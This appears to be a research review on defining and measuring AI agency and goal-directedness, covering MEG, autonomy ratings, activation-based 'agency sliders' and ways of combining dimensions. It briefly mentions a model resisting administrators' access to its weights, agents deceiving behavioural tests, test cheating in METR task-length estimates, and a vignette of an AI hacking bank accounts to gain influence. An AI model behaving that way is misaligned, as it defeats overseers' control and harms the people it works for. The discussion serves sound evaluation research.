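In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the causal definition, which two of them had helped to write. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. The same situation contains an agent if the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, but not if the modeller omits those labels.

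One alternative to a list is a single number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG measures how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it or away from it. The supposed goal is a utility function U that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse might pursue cheese well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every rate of success it could have. For each rate they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This produces a family of predictions that differ only in a number β. At β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it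 goes for the cheese more and more reliably. For a simple problem like this one, the formula is:

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln p(d | s, β) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is what it does in situation s, and p is the predicted probability of that action. There are n available actions, so each has probability 1/n under pure chance. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

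Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 90%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. For a prediction of 50% each way, the average is ln(1/2), or about −0.693. The difference is about 0.37.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
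|---|---|
| 50% (at random) | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | ln 2, about 0.69 |
| 0% | ln 2, about 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the highest possible score because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident as always reaching the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

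MEG also largely answers Ngo's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the person using it can choose utility functions that depend only on outcomes, not on the system's own actions. The twitching robot would get the maximum score for its own twitches but zero for anything the twitches don't affect. For the same reason, there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

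MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a program that crosses a small grid while avoiding a cliff. The program scored lower the more often it moved at random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The best policy for the one-square target scored about 38, and the best policies for the larger targets scored between 17 and 21, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the program is aiming at it. These scores are far above 0.69 because the formula adds up many decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. When they instead scored the program against whichever goal best explained its behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, because the program always went to the nearest target squares and so its behaviour looked aimed at only those.

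That result illustrates an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They ask how anyone could tell whether a tennis player wants to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the grid, the search settled on a narrower goal than the one that had produced the policy, and behaviour in that one environment gives no reason to correct it.

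Their other examples vary in strength. In a grid with no cheese, they argue, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. But MEG is zero there for every mouse, as they acknowledge, and zero seems right when nothing the mouse does could affect whether it gets cheese. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is again zero if every route is equally good, since the only available prediction is chance. A case with two mice is more troubling. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best move depends on what the first expects it to do. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and AI agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents.

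Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. A relative measure could still be useful to someone looking for a particular goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to stop its administrators from accessing its weights. A safety team could look for that goal without first listing every other goal the model might have.

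### Several conditions with one source

A single definition can also have several parts, provided that something connects them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

- individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the line;
- interactional asymmetry: the system actively adjusts how it interacts with its environment, at least some of the time;
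- normativity: it does so according to goals or norms of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
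| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts apply only to the interaction in question. The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor isn't something the person does.

Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether their list is ad hoc, chosen to fit their intuitions. They answer by describing a type of organisation that would produce all three conditions. On this account, an agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down if separated. A bacterium's chemistry builds its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together, which gives the bacterium a boundary. Some circumstances keep the network going and others destroy it, which gives it norms. The bacterium also swims towards food, which helps keep the network going. This is probably the best reply to the critic's first question, because it explains why the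 three conditions belong together and why another, such as speech, doesn't belong with them.

The definition, however, excludes most of the systems that worry people in AI governance. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive, and they allow that the processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. But they think people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts move together and it does something its designer or an observer finds useful. An AI assistant that loses its user's savings doesn't break down as a result. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* therefore requires only that a system have some freedom in how it pursues the goals it receives, not that it generate its own.

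### Whether the conditions depend on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four. They argue that none holds absolutely, because each depends on a choice that somebody makes before looking at the system. They call these choices together a reference frame.

The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick might or might not include the stick, and a thermostat's might or might not include the heater. The second choice is which causal variables to use when asking whether the system is the source of its own actions. For this step Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, their procedure will label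 that decision's direct effects as decisions.

The third is what counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out takes an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The last is which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room gets cold is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

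Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a proof nor a mathematical definition of a frame. The argument works better for some conditions than for others. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the first step, because they require a boundary that the system produces for itself. They argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they suggest that one frame might be better than another at predicting or explaining what a system does.

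Agency can depend on a reference frame and still be scientific. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are real. But physicists have exact rules for converting one speed into the other, and Abel and colleagues offer no comparable rules for agency.

The argument doesn't support lists either, because anyone rating Waymo's autonomy first has to decide whether the remote staff who help the car are part of the system.

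### What the list-makers can reply

Defenders of lists can reasonably object that the causal definition includes too much. Even a thermostat counts as an agent if its designer is treated as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Ngo means something much stronger by a goal-directed system, but add that each of his six traits is open to interpretation. They present their test as a way to tell whether a system is really trying to influence something or only happens to affect it. This distinction is useful for a recommendation system, but a regulator who knew only that a system had passed the test would not know whether to worry about it.

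The same is true of MEG. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69. A program that chooses between two ways to black out a city, and picks the more damaging one nine times out of ten, scores 0.37. These scores would be a poor basis for safety rules, since the more dangerous system gets the lower one. MacDermott and colleagues could fairly answer that MEG measures one element of agency, was not meant to measure harm, and is better for keeping the two apart. But the regulator would then need separate measures of how much the program can affect and how widely it operates, which are close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy and generality.

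People who apply the causal definition also tend to reintroduce dimensions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* adopts the definition and divides it into three conditions: the system generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. Each condition has three levels. A driverless car and an advanced robotic gripper both model the effects of their actions, but the gripper ranks higher on adaptation because it revises its policy after failed grasps, while the car only adjusts its driving to the conditions. A language model ranks below both on representing outcomes because, according to the paper, it represents only correlations between prompts and responses. The thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. The result is a profile with a minimum requirement, much like Bent's.

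Some of the researchers behind the causal definition have also written a list. In a forum post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues name eight dimensions of agency. One is degrees of freedom, meaning the range of options a system has, and another is its influence on the world. Four concern adaptation: how fast the system adapts, how well it adapts, how many changes in the environment it can cope with, and how many different goals it can take on. The last two are coherence and self-preservation. The researchers say AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

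This list has an advantage over most of the others because every item describes the strength or quality of a causal relationship, which gives a reason to include some things and leave others out. It includes generality, as the range of goals a system can adapt to, but leaves out normative alignment and also freedom from human supervision, which nearly every governance list includes. The post doesn't claim that the eight items are separate from one another, and it leaves to future work whether a smaller set of independent dimensions underlies them all.

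## What the lists measure and whether their parts vary independently

The lists by Ngo, Chan et al., Shavit et al., Dung, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contain 23 items in total. Some items describe how a system makes decisions, some describe what it can achieve, and others describe what people allow it to do or access.

| List | How the system decides | What it can achieve | What people let it do or reach |
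|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility | | |
| Chan and colleagues | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Underspecification | Directness of impact |
| Shavit and colleagues | | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability | Independent execution |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, planning, intentionality | | Autonomy, efficacy |
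| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy, efficacy |

Connecting a model to a bank account changes none of the dimensions in Ngo's row, but it probably raises the model's efficacy, as Dung uses the term and as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do.

Several items fit their column only roughly. Independent execution mixes reliability, which is an ability, with freedom from supervision. Autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account also mixes the two, since a car that can't drive in snow isn't fully autonomous no matter how much its owner trusts it. Efficacy in their account depends partly on capability, and autonomy in Dung's account depends partly on learning. Goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' account concerns only how a system acts, but people usually treat such behaviour as evidence of how it decides.

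The names are a poor guide to which items match. Dung defines autonomy and efficacy differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Shavit and colleagues include breadth in goal complexity, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not. Ngo uses "goal-directed" for the combination of six traits, while Dung counts even a bacterium as minimally goal-directed. Chan and colleagues' definition of planning covers systems that make predictions a long way ahead, so a climate model that forecasts the year 2100 seems to do long-term planning although it makes no decisions. Dung's definition requires a planner to value some outcomes as steps towards others, which excludes the climate model.

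Other items have different names but nearly the same meaning. Ngo's consequentialism is close to Dung's demanding form of goal-directedness, because both concern choosing actions by the value of their outcomes. Ngo's flexibility resembles Shavit and colleagues' adaptability, and Dung's efficacy is what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact.

### Whether agency includes capability

Half of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions concern what a system can achieve. They write that "more capable AI agents can form or pursue more complex goals", and call goal complexity a critical dimension of an agent's overall capability. For generality, they draw on Morris and colleagues, who define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system that becomes competent at more tasks therefore becomes more of an agent.

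They don't apply this consistently to efficacy. They credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain, but give it an efficacy of only 1 because it can't change the rules of Go or affect anything outside the game. If they had treated its mastery as comprehensive impact in a simulated environment, AlphaGo would have scored 3 on their matrix.

Boddy and Joseph take the opposite view in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025). They want a measure of agency that is independent of intelligence, and they propose three dimensions:

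- Preference rigidity: how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. A rigid system might favour one kind of solution whatever the task requires.
- Independent operation: how far a system can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions from the context instead of repeatedly asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence: how continuously a system pursues its goals despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails but keeping the same goal.

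They say these dimensions appear most often in writing on agency across several disciplines, and they offer them only as a starting point. Preference rigidity is a surprising choice, since none of the five lists in the table includes it. Ngo's coherence is the most similar item.

Boddy and Joseph argue that existing tests of AI agents mix agency with intelligence, because they mostly measure reasoning, choice of tools and the share of tasks completed. Suppose two assistants fail to book a train, one because it can't understand the timetable and the other because it stops at the first error message, despite understanding the timetable. A test that counts completed bookings records the same result for both, although only the second assistant lacked persistence. Boddy and Joseph make the same complaint about METR's tests of long tasks. They think Vending-Bench, which tests whether agents behave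 coherently over long periods, reveals failures of consistency but provides no way to measure agency separately from intelligence.

The complaint is fair, but their own definitions also partly measure ability. Making "reasonable" assumptions takes intelligence, as does finding a new strategy after a failure. A weak model that guesses wildly and never asks for help operates with as little oversight as a strong one, yet the wording seems to rate it lower. They could fix this by measuring only whether a system carries on without asking, and rating the quality of its assumptions separately.

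Part of this dispute is only about whether to record capability as part of agency or separately. Two systems might be equally rigid, independent and persistent, while only one of them can write a working computer virus. Anyone estimating the harm they could do has to know about that difference, whether or not it counts as a difference in agency. But if capability is part of agency, more capable systems will be more agentic partly by definition. The narrower definition has the clear advantage of letting researchers find out whether capability and agency rise together, and letting developers try to build a very capable system with little agency.

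### Reading agency from a model's activations

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring their dimensions from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They build on work by Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 trained linear probes to detect how a language model represented its user's age, gender, education and social position. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the total distinguishes, for example, older users from younger ones. Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard on which users could change what the model represented about them.

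Boddy and Joseph would replace the facts about the user with facts about the agent. Their "agency sliders" would work as follows:

1. Researchers train probes on scenarios with several steps, separately for each dimension. One probe reads the dimension, and another supplies a direction in which to push the activations.
2. They choose the layers of the network where a push has the largest effect on tasks that they did not use for training.
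3. An operator sets the slider for, say, goal persistence to a number between −1 and 1.
4. While the model runs, a controller changes its activations from h to h + αv, where v is the direction for persistence and α is the size of the push.
5. The controller adjusts α until the reading probe's score matches the slider.

An operator could set each dimension to suit the job. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it remains reliable. A research assistant could have more independence.

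They expect this method to cope better with deception than behavioural tests, because an agent might manipulate its output more easily than its internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a similar reason for looking beyond behaviour. A system with the wrong objectives may still seem competent and helpful because good behaviour serves those objectives, so task success becomes weaker evidence about their objectives as systems improve. The paper adds that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is still limited and often anecdotal.

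Boddy and Joseph propose the sliders but report no test of them, and say the approach needs empirical validation across different domains and kinds of agent. One reason for doubt is that Chen and colleagues' probes detected fairly simple facts about a person, whereas persistence is a pattern of behaviour over many steps and may not correspond to any single direction in the activations.

The sliders might also interfere with one another. If w is the list of weights in the rigidity probe, pushing the activations by αv in the same layer changes the rigidity reading by α(w · v). That change is zero only if w and v are at right angles. Otherwise, turning down persistence shifts the rigidity reading too. A push could also make the model worse at its tasks, in which case the slider would change intelligence along with agency. Researchers could check for both effects by moving one slider at a time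 and measuring everything else.

### Separating willingness from skill

Behavioural tests can also separate agency from ability, at least for one dimension. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a system's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Everitt and colleagues object that earlier measures, including MEG, ignore differences in capability. A mouse that misses the cheese because of its poor sense of smell gets a lower MEG score than a mouse with a good nose, even if both try equally hard.

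Their formula compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant skills:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

All results are averages. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its skills, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

For example, suppose two models have to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. Both models build towers that average 16.2 cm, a gain of 1.2 cm. If the first model measures blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm, a gain of 1.8 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. If the second measures less accurately and could reach only 16.2 cm, its score is 1. The scores differ even though the towers are equally tall on average, because the first model could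 have built taller ones. (These results are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on four tasks with simulated blocks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with an imprecise instrument and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
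| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same three skills, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build | All five skills |

Everitt and colleagues made building harder by replacing a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adding irrelevant Wikipedia text to a fifth of the updates it received. Each model did every task and every separate test 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. The researchers then used the errors from the separate tests to simulate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used its skills fully.

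Most models fell short of this standard on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on information gathering could have been due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. The longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop in performance.

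Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness scores because they built about as well as expected from their results on the separate parts of the task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when tested on that alone, yet did no better than the other models on the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait.

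This is the best evidence here that a dimension of agency can vary separately from ability. It depends on the assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would appear unskilled but fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a model might cut its measurements short because its training rewarded brief answers, which would make it less directed towards the goal in the prompt but not necessarily towards goals in general. All the tests involved blocks, and the models are now old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but could not test them systematically because those models often made up the environment's responses.

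### Task length as a measure of goal complexity

Task length, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest as a proxy for goal complexity, doesn't separate willingness from skill. A model that fails a ten-hour programming task may have been unable to break the goal into steps, programmed badly, or stopped checking its work, and the result is the same in each case.

Another problem is that estimates can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR estimated the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring method. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and the two longer ones are well beyond the 16 hours that its tasks can reliably measure.

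Whether to count cheating as success depends on what the test is for. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure. The choice is harder for someone studying agency, because finding an unexpected route to a high score may take a lot of planning. But cheating may also mean that the model pursued a simpler goal than the one people gave it, such as passing the test instead of writing the program. Task length describes the goal people set, so it is a good guide to the complexity of the system's goal only if the two goals are the same.

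### Whether one part makes sense without another

Two dimensions might always rise and fall together, even if researchers could measure each accurately. Dimensions are independent in meaning if people can define each without the other, independent in fact if some systems are high on one and low on the other, and independent under intervention if someone can change one without changing the other.

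In Ngo's account, planning and flexibility are only partly independent in meaning. A system can plan without being flexible if it works out a long sequence of actions and follows it whatever happens. But Ngo defines flexibility as adapting one's plans when circumstances change, so a system that makes no plans can't be flexible. Some combinations of ratings are therefore impossible, and a low rating for flexibility may add nothing to a low rating for planning.

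The dependence comes from Ngo's wording. Shavit and colleagues' definition of adaptability doesn't mention plans, so an insect that makes no plans but reacts well to a new obstacle could be somewhat adaptable. Using this definition would make Ngo's traits more independent, but would lose the connection with resisting shutdown.

Wilson and colleagues would merge some of Dung's dimensions. They argue that "autonomy" and "intentionality" are roughly interchangeable when applied to an action, because an action is autonomous to the extent that it comes from the system's own beliefs and desires. Someone who acts on another person's behalf is less autonomous because the action conforms to the other person's wishes. This makes sense for their definition of autonomy but not for Dung's, which counts a video game character that keeps moving without a prompt as minimally autonomous even if it has no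 beliefs.

### Whether the parts come apart in actual systems

Wissuchek and Zschech's ratings give one example of planning and action varying independently in real products, since Copilot Agents act without planning and Deep Research plans without acting on other software. But two products rated by the same researchers are not much evidence about AI systems in general.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rated ten applications without running them. Developers had built all ten with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to one another. Three researchers read the applications' code and rated five attributes:

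| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory or computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Internet and host computer |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | Fixed in advance | Flexible but limited in length | Unlimited |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
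| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Some ratings come almost directly from a setting, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Others require judgment. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools in ways that are hard to find in the code.

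Orchestration and human involvement, the two attributes on which the raters agreed most, can vary independently. The application Composio has interactions fixed in advance but never consults its user, while GPT-Academic has unlimited interactions and always consults its user. Cihon and colleagues treat both attributes as parts of oversight, so even a single dimension such as autonomy can contain parts that vary independently.

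Actions and environment seem to be more closely related. Sixteen pairs of applications have different ratings for actions. In 15 of them, the application with more freedom to act also has the less restricted environment, and in the other pair the environments have the same rating. Cihon and colleagues do not report this count. Every pair includes one of the same two applications, and the raters agreed least about actions, so the pattern may not hold for other systems.

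Reading code avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent, but it shows more about what developers permit than about what the agent will do. It can also give an incomplete picture of supervision, because one agent may consult its user regularly while directing many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. The answer probably depends on what the agent can do between approvals.

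A better test would use many more systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products, including autonomy level, tools, memory and rules for human approval. Someone could use it to check whether products with more extensive memory tend to have higher autonomy levels, or whether agents that operate a web browser need approval less often than business software.

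The index is much less useful for finding out whether autonomy, goal complexity and generality go together, because it leaves out products that fall short on any of them. AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo, all good examples of systems high on one dimension and low on another, would each fail at least one requirement. Leaving out low ratings can hide a correlation. Among professional basketball players, for example, height may seem to have little to do with skill because so few of them are short.

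The index's compilers also rated the most capable version of each product that users could easily configure, which makes the products look more alike. They used public information and did not test the products' behaviour, and they found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. A useful next step would be to rate all 95 of the original candidates on every dimension, including the ones the compilers rejected. Nearly all the products in the index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If two products use the same model but differ in autonomy, the difference probably comes from how their developers set them up.

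### Whether people can change one part alone

Autonomy and goal complexity are a good pair for testing whether one dimension can be changed without changing the other, because developers often want to change only one of them. Switching off Claude Code's requests for permission raises its autonomy but leaves the goals it can handle much the same. Changing only goal complexity is harder, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both. A developer could offset the added autonomy by requiring approval more often, but that would be a second change.

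This probably applies more widely. People can often change the items in the last column of the table at the start of this section one at a time, by adjusting a permission or a connection. But they mostly change how a system decides by training it, and the pressures Ngo describes push several traits upwards together.

Autonomy is difficult to vary alone, even in fiction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado gave people one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only tells it to make money. In the third, the user gives it no such goal, and the AI decides for itself that money would give it more influence in society. Carro and Lagnado say that only autonomy changes between the stories, but the third also seems to change goal complexity.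 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generating one's own goals in their highest level of goal complexity, and an AI that wants money in order to gain influence has added a subgoal. People rated how far the AI caused the loss at 62 out of 100 in the first story, 80 in the second and 78 in the third. The last two ratings don't differ significantly, so the extra changes in the third story made little difference to people's judgments.

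Everitt and colleagues tried to change goal-directedness with a prompt, which presumably doesn't affect how well a model can measure a block. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". On the information-gathering task, the encouraging prompt improved the model's results and the discouraging one worsened them, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its results on separate tests suggested it could. A prompt can therefore change goal-directedness alone, but not by much.

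Efficacy can also depend on what a system knows, at least when it is measured by empowerment, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest. Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated agent that can go left, go right or look at a cue. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock. At first, left and right look the same to the agent because each has an even chance of cheese, so only two of its actions have distinguishable results and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After it looks at the cue, which shows where the cheese is, all three actions have different expected results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it goes left or right first, empowerment falls to zero because it can't leave that side.

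The agent's empowerment increased between the first two calculations because it learned something, while its tools and freedom stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues measured how much control the agent believes it would have over its next observation if it could choose any action. They also describe a version that takes the agent's preferences into account. Under that version, an agent that wants cheese has no empowerment, because only one choice, looking at the cue first, is consistent with what it wants.

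## Whether the dimensions can be combined into one score

People who say that AI systems are becoming more agentic usually mean more agentic overall. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might agree on a level of agency above which a system would not be allowed to work in fields such as energy, finance or criminal justice. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* also proposes agency ceilings, along with insurance whose price depends on agency. Setting either the ceilings or the insurance prices seems to require a single measure of agency.

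The main lists describe agency as a matter of degree, but none of them includes weights for the dimensions. Chan and colleagues call for measures of agency so that researchers can study when it causes harm. However, they say only that a system has more agency the more it has of their four characteristics, "particularly in combination".

That phrase doesn't fit the simplest rule, which is to add up the ratings. In a sum, raising directness of impact from 1 to 2 adds one point whether the system plans well or badly. If the ratings for directness and planning are multiplied, the same change adds three points for a system with a planning rating of 3 and one point for a system rated 1. This is closer to what Chan and colleagues seem to have in mind. But a product is zero whenever one rating is zero, so a system that lacked one characteristic would have no agency however much it had of the others,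 which Chan and colleagues don't claim.

### Ranking four systems

The choice of rule for combining the dimensions matters even for the four systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate. The ratings for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order, are 3, 1, 2 and 1 for AlphaGo; 2, 2, 3 and 3 for ChatGPT-3.5; 3, 3, 4 and 3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and 4, 4, 4 and 2 for Waymo.

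Dung's rule ranks one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Three of the six pairs can be ranked this way. Claude has more agency than both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked because each system scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. ChatGPT-3.5 is less autonomous than AlphaGo but scores higher on every other dimension, and Waymo is less general than both language models.

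Any rule that ranks all four has to go beyond this, and reasonable rules disagree about which system comes first. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel calculate none of these scores.)

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 | Waymo | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 | Waymo |
| Count generality twice | 8 | 13 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| Count generality three times | 9 | 16 | 19 | 18 | Claude |
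| Multiply the ratings | 6 | 36 | 108 | 128 | Waymo |
| Take the lowest rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Claude |
| Take the highest rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

In a weighted sum, the order of the top two systems, Claude and Waymo, depends on the weights. If a, e and g are the weights for autonomy, efficacy and generality, Claude's total minus Waymo's is g − a − e, so Claude is ahead exactly when generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. The weight on goal complexity doesn't affect the difference because both systems score 4 on it.

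Even equal weighting involves a choice, because its effect depends on how someone divided up the dimensions. Suppose a researcher split generality into breadth of tasks and breadth of domains, and gave each system its old generality rating on both. Claude and Waymo would then tie at 16, even though the researcher had learned nothing new about them. If the researcher split autonomy instead, as Cihon and colleagues do when they rate orchestration and human involvement separately, Waymo's lead would probably grow.

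The totals also depend on how the levels are numbered, because the scales are only ordinal. Renumbering generality levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7 would not change the order of the systems on any dimension, but it would raise Claude's plain total to 15 while Waymo's stayed at 14. Whenever each of two systems is ahead on at least one dimension, widening the gap between the right two levels far enough can put either system on top. Only the three pairs that Dung's rule settles keep their order however the levels are renumbered in this way.

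### The score inside efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid a total for the profile, but their efficacy levels already combine two ratings. Their matrix follows a simple rule, though they don't write it out. Give constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact the values 1, 2 and 3, and give simulated, mediated and physical environments the values 0, 1 and 2. Then:

efficacy = 0 if the system only observes; otherwise, impact + environment

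For example, a system with intermediate impact in a physical environment gets 2 + 2 = 4, which is Waymo's level.

Adding the scores makes one step up in impact count the same as one step up in environment, so a robot that can make only small changes to a room ties with a program that has intermediate influence through people. If environment counted double, the robot would score 5 and the program 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for such adjustments, so they presumably don't regard the tie as a fact about the systems themselves.

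Observers get a score of 0 under a different rule from the one used for the other scores. Under that other rule, an observer with an impact value of 0 in a physical environment would get 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 0, so an important environment can't make up for a complete lack of impact. A combined score can have exceptions like this as well as weights, and the exception may matter more than the weights.

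Both choices were made because the levels are supposed to represent potential impact and the risk that comes with it. A system that can't affect anything creates no direct risk wherever it is, while a small mistake with a physical object can be hard to undo. Somebody could dispute the exact numbers, but they are at least meant to measure something specific, so they can be right or wrong. It is much less clear what a total for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality would measure.

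### What "more agentic" might mean

Other words raise the same problem. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) discusses words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "democratic", whose application depends on several dimensions. One country may have fairer elections than another but protect basic liberties less well, and people still ask which is more democratic.

Sometimes a speaker has only one respect in mind. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention Kennedy's suggestion that "large", said of a city, can refer to either its population or its sprawl. Sassoon (2017), in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, also points out that such adjectives have several possible interpretations, which linguists need to consider when they test how an adjective's scale works. A programmer who says that Claude Code became more agentic when she switched off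 its requests for permission may mean only that it became more autonomous, and that claim doesn't require weighting different dimensions. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply to Kennedy that "large" can also depend on population and sprawl together, and "more agentic" often seems to have this kind of overall meaning.

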